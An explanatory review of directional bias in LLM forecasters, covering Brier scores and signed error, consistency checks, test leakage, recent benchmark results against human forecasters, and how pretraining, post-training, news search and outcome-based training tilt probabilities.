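# Bias in LLM forecasters: what training puts in and what interaction between agents adds

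## LLM forecasters and how bias in a forecast is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. An LLM forecaster is an LLM used, alone or with search and other tools, to estimate the probability of an event, such as a government falling before June. Companies, researchers and hobbyists now run hundreds of LLM forecasters on questions about elections, wars, court rulings, company results and the economy, and a few firms trade on the forecasts.

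A forecaster has a directional bias if its probabilities for a particular kind of question are too high, or too low, on average. Random errors mostly cancel over many questions, but a directional bias remains however many are asked. For example, a model that overestimates the probability of every peace agreement by ten percentage points is biased, even if it is excellent at ranking which talks are most likely to succeed. The bias may come from the text and feedback used in training. It may also appear, shrink or grow when several models pool their forecasts, read one another's reasoning or trade in a market. Testing these possibilities requires a measure that separates directional bias from ordinary inaccuracy, which the usual forecasting scores don't do.

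### What the model receives and returns

The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs a set of in-house bots that share one prompt, which illustrates the basic design of an LLM forecaster. The prompt contains the question, a paragraph of background, the criteria for resolving the question Yes or No, a news summary from a search service, and today's date. The model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a story that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, then its reasoning, and finally a percentage. Each bot runs the prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the answers.

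That prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The advice is reasonable, since 67% of the yes/no questions in the platform's spring 2026 bot tournament resolved No. But it also pushes forecasts in one direction, and that push comes from whoever wrote the prompt. A measured bias therefore reflects the model, the prompt and the search results together, so two studies of the same model can find different biases just because their prompts or search results differ.

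Stronger systems add other components around the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, outlines one such system, built by the company Cassi AI. It breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

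Much of what shapes an LLM's answer is set before it receives the prompt. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its answers with examples, ratings or rewards. Preference tuning, a common form of post-training, makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a scoring model standing in for them, prefer. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the model's knowledge stops, and search is meant to supply what happened since. Bias could enter at any of these points. The training text might over-report some outcomes, raters might prefer hopeful answers, or a search engine might return mostly one side's press.

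### Scoring a probability

The Brier score for one question is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of the event and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Analysts average both over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and 1.20 if it doesn't. The measures differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, whereas the log loss is 4.6 and would rise without limit as the forecast approached zero.

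Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* gets the best expected score by reporting *q*. (The expected Brier score for reporting *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = *q*.) Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, doesn't reward reporting *q* exactly, since 51% and 99% count the same.

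A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it puts at 70% should happen. Calibration is worth having, but it can be easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question for each about whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to everyone else makes a plainly better forecast, but is much worse calibrated on these questions because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, rather than one in ten.

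None of these measures shows whether forecasts are too high or too low, which requires the signed error, *p* − *y*. Suppose 10 of 20 questions resolve Yes. Forecaster A gives all 20 a probability of 0.7. Forecaster B gives 0.7 to five that resolve Yes and five that resolve No, and 0.3 to the other ten.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Log loss | 0.78 | 0.78 |
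| Average calibration gap, ignoring sign | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean signed error | +0.20 | 0 |

A's errors are −0.3 on the ten Yes questions and +0.7 on the ten No questions, so its average error is +0.20. B's errors are −0.3, −0.7, +0.7 and +0.3, on five questions each, so they average to zero. Events happened half the time whether B gave them a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, so B is overconfident but not biased toward Yes or No.

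A and B tie because the Brier score equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors, which is 0.04 + 0.25 for A and 0 + 0.29 for B. Someone who knew A's mean signed error could subtract 0.2 from every forecast and lower A's score to 0.25, the same score as a constant forecast of 0.5. Shifting all of B's forecasts by a fixed amount would not improve its score. The two records therefore need different corrections, even though three of the four measures are identical.

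### Detecting a directional bias

The direct test for bias is to wait for the outcomes and average the signed errors, but this takes many questions. In the example, each of A's errors is either −0.3 or +0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the mean over 20 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.11. A 95% interval around A's mean error of +0.20 runs from roughly −0.02 to +0.42, so even a mean error that large might be luck. If the events are near even odds, it takes around 400 questions for a bias of five percentage points to be two standard errors from zero, and more for a good chance of detecting it.

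That calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which real ones often aren't. The pitfalls paper gives the example of a system that forecasts, in September 2024, American political and economic events of 2025. Many of those outcomes depend on a single election. A model that leaned towards one party would look either badly biased or very accurate across dozens of questions, depending on who won, but those questions together would provide little more evidence than one event.

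A different approach needs no outcomes at all. Ask the model for the probability of an event, ask separately for the probability that the event does not happen, and check that the answers add up to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, built ten tests of this family. Others cover paraphrases, "and" and "or" combinations, and conditional probabilities. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could lock in, whatever happens, by betting against the model's inconsistent prices. For an event *x* and its negation, with forecasts F(*x*) and F(¬*x*), the guaranteed profit is

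−2 log( √[F(*x*)(1 − F(¬*x*))] + √[(1 − F(*x*))F(¬*x*)] ).

The formula gives forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 a value of about 0.01, which the paper uses as the threshold for failing the test. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their value is about 0.057.

Across the models tested, less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 on questions from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold, using one way of adding up the violations, and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles, using another. The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-preview), and each correlation is based on little more than a dozen forecasters, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A more informative experiment tested a forecaster that adjusts its answers to make them more consistent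 with its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the checks it was optimised for, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

The method has fairly severe limits as a test for directional bias. If a model gives 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.5 to the opposite, at least one number is wrong, but the check can't show which. It also can't detect a coherent bias. Suppose forecaster A, asked the opposite of each of the 20 questions, gives 0.3 every time. The totals are exactly 1 and the guaranteed profit is zero, but the +0.20 lean remains. The check can detect a tendency to agree with a question however it is worded. A model that gives 0.7 to both a statement and its negation favours the word "yes" for reasons that have little to do with the event. Researchers who use only one wording for each question can easily mistake that tendency for optimism about the world.

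The remaining option is to compare the model with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The comparison is available at once, and it removes a lot of noise, because a gap between two probabilities varies much less than a gap between a probability and a 0 or a 1. Prices are also good forecasts on the whole. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, put the Brier score of market prices at 0.077 over 3,175 resolved questions. (That looks spectacular next to the 0.29 in the example, but about half of the market questions in that data had a price within five points of 0 or 1, so many were nearly settled.)

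A market price with a good average score can still be biased on a particular class of question. If traders put a certain kind of event at 60% and it happens half the time, a model that correctly answers 50% will look ten percentage points too low. Conversely, a model that has seen the price and repeats it will show no bias relative to the market, however biased the market is. A gap between model and market therefore shows only that they disagree, and outcomes are needed to establish which was wrong.

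### Leakage: when the test contains the answer

Hundreds of forecasting questions can take months or years to resolve, so researchers usually test models on events that have already happened. They restrict the model to information that was available beforehand and score its forecasts immediately. The problem with this method is leakage, where the model has some access to the outcome it is supposed to forecast, through training, search or the choice of questions. In the pitfalls paper, Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

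The least obvious way a test can give away answers is through its choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses questions from 2021 that have since resolved, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved to Yes. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is No without forecasting. In one published question set, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved by the set's closing date.

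Date-limited searches leak later information in cruder ways. Web pages can change while keeping their stated publication date, and their sidebars and comments can include later news. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January–September 2024, returned a page dated January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. Search rankings can also reveal later events, even when the pages themselves haven't changed. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, probably because later events had affected the search engine's ranking.

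Knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it denied knowing of any later event. When the researchers added a line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the date and place of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They note that the model might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible November visit in October. They also don't claim to have proved that leakage inflated any particular published result, only that the published tests can't rule it out, which seems right.

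Leakage inflates a model's scores and, worse for the study of bias, can hide the bias itself. A model that has seen the answers makes only small errors in either direction, so a bias that would show up on truly unknown events disappears from the test. The selection of questions can also make an unbiased forecaster look biased. News articles report what happened much more than what failed to happen, so questions written from them afterwards tend to resolve Yes. Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 30%. Thirty happen and all are reported, while only twenty of the seventy that don't happen are reported. A test built from the articles has 50 questions, 60% of which resolve Yes. A perfect forecaster, who gave every event a probability of 0.3, has a mean signed error of −0.30 on this test and appears strongly biased towards No.

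"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tries to offset this problem in its questions written from news stories by having a model swap the key names and entities in each one, which produces similar questions with other answers. This helps balance the Yes and No answers, but does less about questions so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance. "Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters" cites a question from another dataset about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a named street in Detroit, and gives what it calls a subjective estimate that over 90% of that dataset's questions have the same flaw.

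Testers can reduce leakage by using only events after the model's public release, by limiting searches to a fixed archive of dated news, and by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the test date. Some instead tell the model to answer as if it were living at an earlier date, an approach that studies of economic forecasts have examined. The only method that rules out leakage is to collect forecasts before the events happen.

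### How accurate LLM forecasters are now

Two long-running projects wait for their questions to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions"). Software generates the other half from templates and time series such as conflict counts, share prices and economic indicators ("dataset questions"). In April 2026 the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported a score of 80.3 for them and 75.8 for the nearest AI, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

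By July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system led the tournament and was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. On a test of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall, the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't demonstrate it. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

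The comparison has little human data. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters each forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison set continuously improving machines against two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. It has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. There is also a dispute over how much the machines' scores on market questions reflect the prices they could see.

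Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving the same questions to bots and to its paid Pro forecasters over the same days, with the Pros' answers hidden from the bots. It scores the ten best bots as a team against ten Pros. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's, so zero is a draw and negative numbers favour the Pros. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which amounts to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros gave it. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, −0.26, which is a relative difference of about a quarter of one percent and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the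 top four places in that season's combined ranking.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People had a large lead in 2024 and early 2025, but the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of question used in these contests.

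This describes the best systems, which use search pipelines and ensembles. Plain models are somewhat behind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the lag at about six months, and in the spring tournament the best of Metaculus's simple in-house bots came 18th out of 173. Research on bias mostly uses plain models, often old ones, so a bias found there may or may not appear in a system that would win a tournament today.

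### Why a good average can hide a bias

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, and its probabilities are 20 points too high on the 50 about ceasefires but unbiased on the rest. By the arithmetic above, this bias adds 0.04 to the Brier score on the ceasefire questions but only 0.002 to the score on all 1,000, a difference no leaderboard could distinguish from noise. The overall mean signed error is +0.01. If the forecaster's probabilities are also 20 points too low on 50 questions about court rulings, the overall mean signed error is zero.

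Errors in forecasts of rare events are even easier to miss. If coups happen in 5% of the cases asked about and a model gives 10% every time, its forecast is double the true rate, but its expected Brier score only rises from 0.0475 to 0.05. Paleka and colleagues point out that the score can also hide skill at forecasting rare events. On a test split evenly between rare events and coin-flip questions, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events but moderate skill on the coin flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

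The average signed error also depends on which subjects the questions cover. Of 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench pool, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. Politics and governance had 335, and law had no category of its own. The 99 questions in the spring contest between bots and Pros were a random sample from a tournament covering 17 subject areas, which would be about six per area if they were evenly spread. With six questions at near-even odds, the standard error of the mean signed error is about 0.20, as large as the lean in the worked example.

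Performance seems to vary by type of question. In that contest, the bot team trailed on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on numerical ones (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on. The evidence is clearer for conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried these about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to still expected top superforecasters to be ahead.

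## How training and source text tilt a probability

Pretraining, post-training and the articles a model reads before answering can each bias its forecasts. To reduce the bias, developers can change the training, but users can only change the question, the prompt and the articles.

### What pretraining teaches about how often things happen

A model that learns to predict text learns how often things happen in writing, which can differ a lot from how often they happen in the world. Suppose 100 pairs of companies enter merger talks and 40 complete a deal. If each completed deal leads to ten articles reporting the result, and each failure to three, then 400 of the 580 articles (69%) report a merger. A model that learned only from those articles would put the chance of a merger at 69% instead of 40%. Models also learn human misjudgements from text. If commentators regularly overrate the chance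 of a technical breakthrough, a model trained on their commentary learns to overrate it too.

Memory of the training text gives a model only a modest ability to tell one question from another. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no background and no search. On the questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the share of questions that resolved Yes would have scored 0.216. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, at 0.234. The Claude models' small advantage may overstate their forecasting ability, since three of the four had listed knowledge cutoffs after the end of June. When a model has so little information about a particular question, its general expectation about how such questions turn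 out has a large effect on the forecast.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the direction of that expectation using 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received each question's title and background and had to reply with a single number, without reasoning or search.

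All three models leaned towards Yes, with a mean signed error of +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. These figures are between four and eight standard errors from zero if the questions are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the lean accounts for only a small part of the models' inaccuracy. Subtracting 0.118 from every GPT-4o forecast would improve its Brier score from 0.183 to about 0.169, still far worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084.

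Leakage probably makes the lean look smaller than it is, since the models date from after many of the events. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and correct. Errors on those questions can't exceed 0.05, so the lean on the other 414 must be larger, at roughly +0.16, +0.10 and +0.19. (Those figures may be somewhat too high, because the filter also removes easy questions that the models answered correctly without having seen the outcome.)

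The reason for the lean toward Yes is less clear. A model might overrate the chance of change, tend to affirm whatever a question asks about, or just hedge. If 35% of the questions in a set resolve Yes, a model that always answers 50% has a mean signed error of +0.15 without any preference for Yes. Spiro doesn't report what share of the questions resolved Yes, and asked each question in only one wording, so the data can't separate these explanations.

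### Whether models inherited the lean from people

Spiro argues that the models learned their bias from people. As evidence, Spiro compares the models' errors, topic by topic, with those of the Metaculus community on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so hardly any forecaster could have consulted a chatbot.

| Topic | Questions before ChatGPT | Mean signed error, models | Mean signed error, people |
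|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The correlation between the two columns of errors is 0.87, but it is based on only five topics. Its p-value is 0.053, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.99. Most of the correlation comes from the 16 technology questions. Without them it falls to about 0.55, which is far from significant with four topics. The choice of topics matters a lot with so few, and the paper is inconsistent about it, since the methods list a "Science/Environment" category where the results have "Society".

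A more basic problem with the comparison is that both columns subtract the same outcomes, so luck in how events turned out moves them together. If three more of the 16 technology questions had resolved Yes, the human error would have been about 0.19 lower, and the models' error would also have dropped. Two groups of forecasters that shared only a tendency to stay away from 0 and 1 would therefore show some correlation across topics. A better test would compare the models' errors on half of each topic's questions with people's errors on the other half.

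Even if the human and model biases really are similar, that wouldn't show that one caused the other. People and models may both have overrated technology because companies announced products that arrived late, or because people who write forecasting questions like ambitious milestones. The correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release, but the change was not significant (p = 0.92), and the later figure comes from about 60 questions, of which eight were on technology and six on health. Spiro calls the analysis suggestive, which seems about right. Inheritance is a plausible explanation for the Yes lean, but this comparison adds little support for it.

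Experiments can test for a causal link by changing the text and comparing the answers. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, using choices about money instead of forecasts. In one study they told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, which shows only that people prefer more money to less. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as in a version where people had accepted fewer units to get it.

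Another of their studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models read about an experiment in which people either avoided bets with possible losses or sought them out, and the models' own choices shifted in the same direction. The shift was about the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. A forecaster with that habit would give a small, noisy study about as much weight as a very large one.

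The experiment closest to Spiro's claim used abstracts of published research. With no abstract, GPT-4o made bets that implied it weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. That ratio was 1.79 after it read an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. So a text that describes a human bias as a bias can still induce it in a model. The effect on Qwen was much smaller, with ratios of 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. The models were also told to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to telling them to copy it. And text in a prompt may work differently from the same text in pretraining, where it is one document among billions. The studies make it more credible that models inherit human errors from their training text, but nobody has yet removed such an error from the text and checked whether forecasts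 improved.

### What post-training changes

The effect of post-training is easier to isolate, because some developers publish the same model before and after it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared eleven such pairs, and also tested 16 finished models from eight providers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop considering online sales. The model gives the probability of the good outcome and, in a separate request, the probability of the bad one. With both answers in percent, the score is

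Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, at −5.1 and −7.7. In control scenarios that stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly, so the deviations arise only when a model has to judge the probability itself.

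Skew is the amount by which a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to more or less than 100%, so it measures consistency rather than optimism. It can't detect a coherent bias. A model that gives every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure has a Skew of zero. In the paper's opening example, a startup has a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is −15, or "pessimistic", even though the model considers success nearly five times as likely as failure. A general tendency to favour Yes, or high numbers, would produce a positive Skew without any optimism.

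The paired questions contain enough information to separate the two. Each pair gives two estimates of the chance of success: the direct answer, and 100 minus the answer about failure. Averaging the estimates cancels any lean that raises both answers equally. The paper reports the two answers separately for six models, and the last column below gives the average.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both wordings |
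|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The Skew scores span 21 points, but the averages span only five. Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, yet both give success a probability of about 47%, so even Haiku's forecasts make failure more likely than success. Cho and Koshiyama notice this problem with GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to inflated answers on both sides, but they still call the overall result "optimistic". The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so there is no way to know whether 47% or 51% is too high or too low.

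The paper gives only the Skew for the comparison before and after post-training. After post-training, the Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models. It rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models and by 53.5 points in one small Gemma model. It fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, but the untuned version of that model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. Two of the untuned Llama models gave one only about 60% of the time.

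This is good evidence that post-training can change how readily a model gives high probabilities to whatever the question asks about, and that the direction depends on the developer's method. It isn't evidence that post-training makes models hopeful. Post-training also made some models more coherent. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, where zero is perfect, and the smallest Llama went from −33.7 to +7.3. Llama-3.1-8B moved further from zero, from +1.9 to +21.9. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training rewards truthfulness more and Llama's rewards helpfulness more.

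The lean seems to come from the model rather than from the English wording of the questions. In a comparison of 17 models across six languages, scores varied much more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points).

### Leaning towards Yes or towards No

Most of these results show a lean towards Yes, but some earlier studies found the opposite. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose pretraining ended in July 2022, on 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. They asked separately about each event and its opposite. The answers averaged 25% for the event and 60% for the opposite, a total of only 85–86%, so PaLM 2 leaned towards low numbers whichever way they asked the question.

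Its forecasts still had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. The paper's scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so the original wording produced a mean signed error of almost zero. The reversed wording implied an average of 40% for the same events, an error of about +0.15. A test with only the original wording would have found no directional bias, because a tendency to give low numbers happened to suit questions that mostly resolved No.

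To correct for this, Pratt and colleagues scored the Yes and No questions separately and averaged the two results. The market did better on that measure, scoring 0.175 to PaLM 2's 0.196. But the correction probably goes too far, because it treats the questions as if half had resolved Yes and so penalises a forecaster who gives honest low probabilities to unlikely events. Their more useful finding is that telling the model to write a rationale before its answer consistently raised its probabilities, so even a neutral-sounding instruction can shift a forecast.

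*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a second contrary result, from survey-style questions. Braun tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. Five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral version offered two options ("Valid" or "Void"), and other versions asked for a Yes or a No. In English, the models rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often when asked yes/no questions. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 2,145 times in the yes/no version.

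Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The evidence is a version that asked "Do you disagree…?", where No means accepting the first option. Braun compares the number of No answers there with the number of times the models had *rejected* the first option in the neutral version. But since No means accepting the first option, the equivalent comparison is with the number of times they had accepted it. On that comparison, No became rarer for all five models, falling from 2,129 to 1,476 for GPT-4o. All five also answered these questions Yes more often than No. The English results therefore fit a lean towards rejecting the first option better than a lean towards the word "no". The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

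Neither study directly contradicts Spiro, because they used different models and different kinds of question, and Braun's models weren't forecasting. The results most likely differ because the direction of the bias varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No on the same test. The prompt matters too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a prompt that asked for a narrative led two Claude Sonnet models to give about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

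Users can partly protect themselves by asking each question in both directions and averaging the results. This removes the part of the lean that depends on wording but leaves any bias about the world. For PaLM 2, averaging 25% and 40% gives about 32%, almost the same as the human market's average of 33%. Both were seven or eight points too high, so averaging would have made the forecast more coherent but less accurate than the 25% figure alone.

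### What the news adds

Forecasters that search generally need articles to learn what happened after their training ended, but the articles can also add a bias of their own. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this on 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered once without news and once with up to ten snippets published before the question's creation date.

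The news made little difference overall. Correct answers rose from 94 to 99 for GPT-5, but fell from 99 to 94 for GPT-4.1, from 95 to 92 for Claude and from 94 to 88 for DeepSeek-R1. The effect varied more by topic. All four models did better on finance with news, and GPT-4.1 went from 10 correct answers out of 25 to 17. On entertainment, three did worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 17 to 10. With 25 questions per topic, many of these differences could be chance.

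The paper also reports Brier scores, but at least some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 was correct on 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions without news. A forecast on the correct side of 50% adds at most 0.25 to the total, and one on the wrong side adds at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.34, yet the reported score is 0.40. The models gave an answer and a "confidence" figure, and the printed examples suggest that this figure sometimes meant the probability of Yes and sometimes confidence in the chosen answer.

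The most informative part is a set of cases in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Karkar and Chopra sort them into three kinds of mistake:

- **Recency.** One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model answered No because the index was close to a level it had struggled to pass. With headlines about record highs and analysts raising their targets, it switched to Yes.
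- **Rumour.** Another asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first answered No, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. It changed to Yes after reading headlines that described a rise as likely, though nobody had put one into effect.
- **Misread definitions.** A third asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. The model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it switched to that meaning and answered No.

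The first two mistakes made Yes look too likely, as we would expect when few articles cover things that don't happen. A model that treats the amount of coverage as evidence will overestimate the probability of events in the news. The third mistake could push the probability either way, depending on which wrong meaning the search engine returns results for.

The paper gives one example of each kind and doesn't count how often they occurred, so the examples can't establish an average tilt. They also leave out questions where news corrected a wrong answer. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, did find that English-language news tilted forecasts about territory in Ukraine in a consistent direction.

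In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios, such as that a startup's founder has ten years of experience in the industry, or none. Forecasts for the two versions differed by 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Some difference is reasonable, because the sentence is relevant. But a search engine that returns mostly favourable facts could move a forecast by about as much as the largest leans described above, even if the articles contain no false statements.

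### Training on resolved questions

Pretraining rewards a model for imitating what people wrote. With resolved questions, the reward can depend on what happened instead. The model forecasts an event, the trainer scores the forecast against the outcome, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a model gives 60% to a class of events that happen 40% of the time, it scores worse on average than if it had said 40%, so training should push it towards 40%, even if many columnists say 60%. In principle, this could remove biases from every earlier stage.

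Rewards based on single outcomes are noisy. Levy (2025) illustrates this with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a University of Oxford thesis. The right probability of a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, an answer of 100% earns the highest reward. Over many rolls, 1/6 earns the most reward overall, but training on real events uses a limited number of questions, each of which resolves once.

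Levy tested how much this matters by training a small Qwen model on school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for the correct number. Another treated that number as the probability of an event and replaced it with 0 or 100 by a weighted coin flip. In one run, the model trained on coin flips learned nearly as well as the model trained on correct answers. In a second run, with different flips, it did little better than a model rewarded only for using the correct answer format.

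For the main experiment, Levy therefore replaced outcomes with market prices. The training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, each with a summary of current information, and the reward rose as the forecast got closer to the price. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Both the training and the test rewarded agreement with traders, so this result doesn't establish that the small model was better at predicting events. Levy also trained on resolved questions, which worked less well.

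Li and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that one system trained to search and forecast approached the calibration of human crowds, and that training on Polymarket questions narrowed but did not close the gap with superforecasters. These results concern overall accuracy or calibration, so they don't show whether the training removed a directional bias.

Training of this kind could leave a bias in place or create one in several ways. The most obvious is through market prices, because a model that learns to match them also learns their errors. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites evidence that markets overprice long shots and underprice favourites, especially when the contract is far from expiring. The paper itself finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Training on prices is less noisy than training on outcomes, but it copies whatever bias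 the market has, which training on outcomes avoids.

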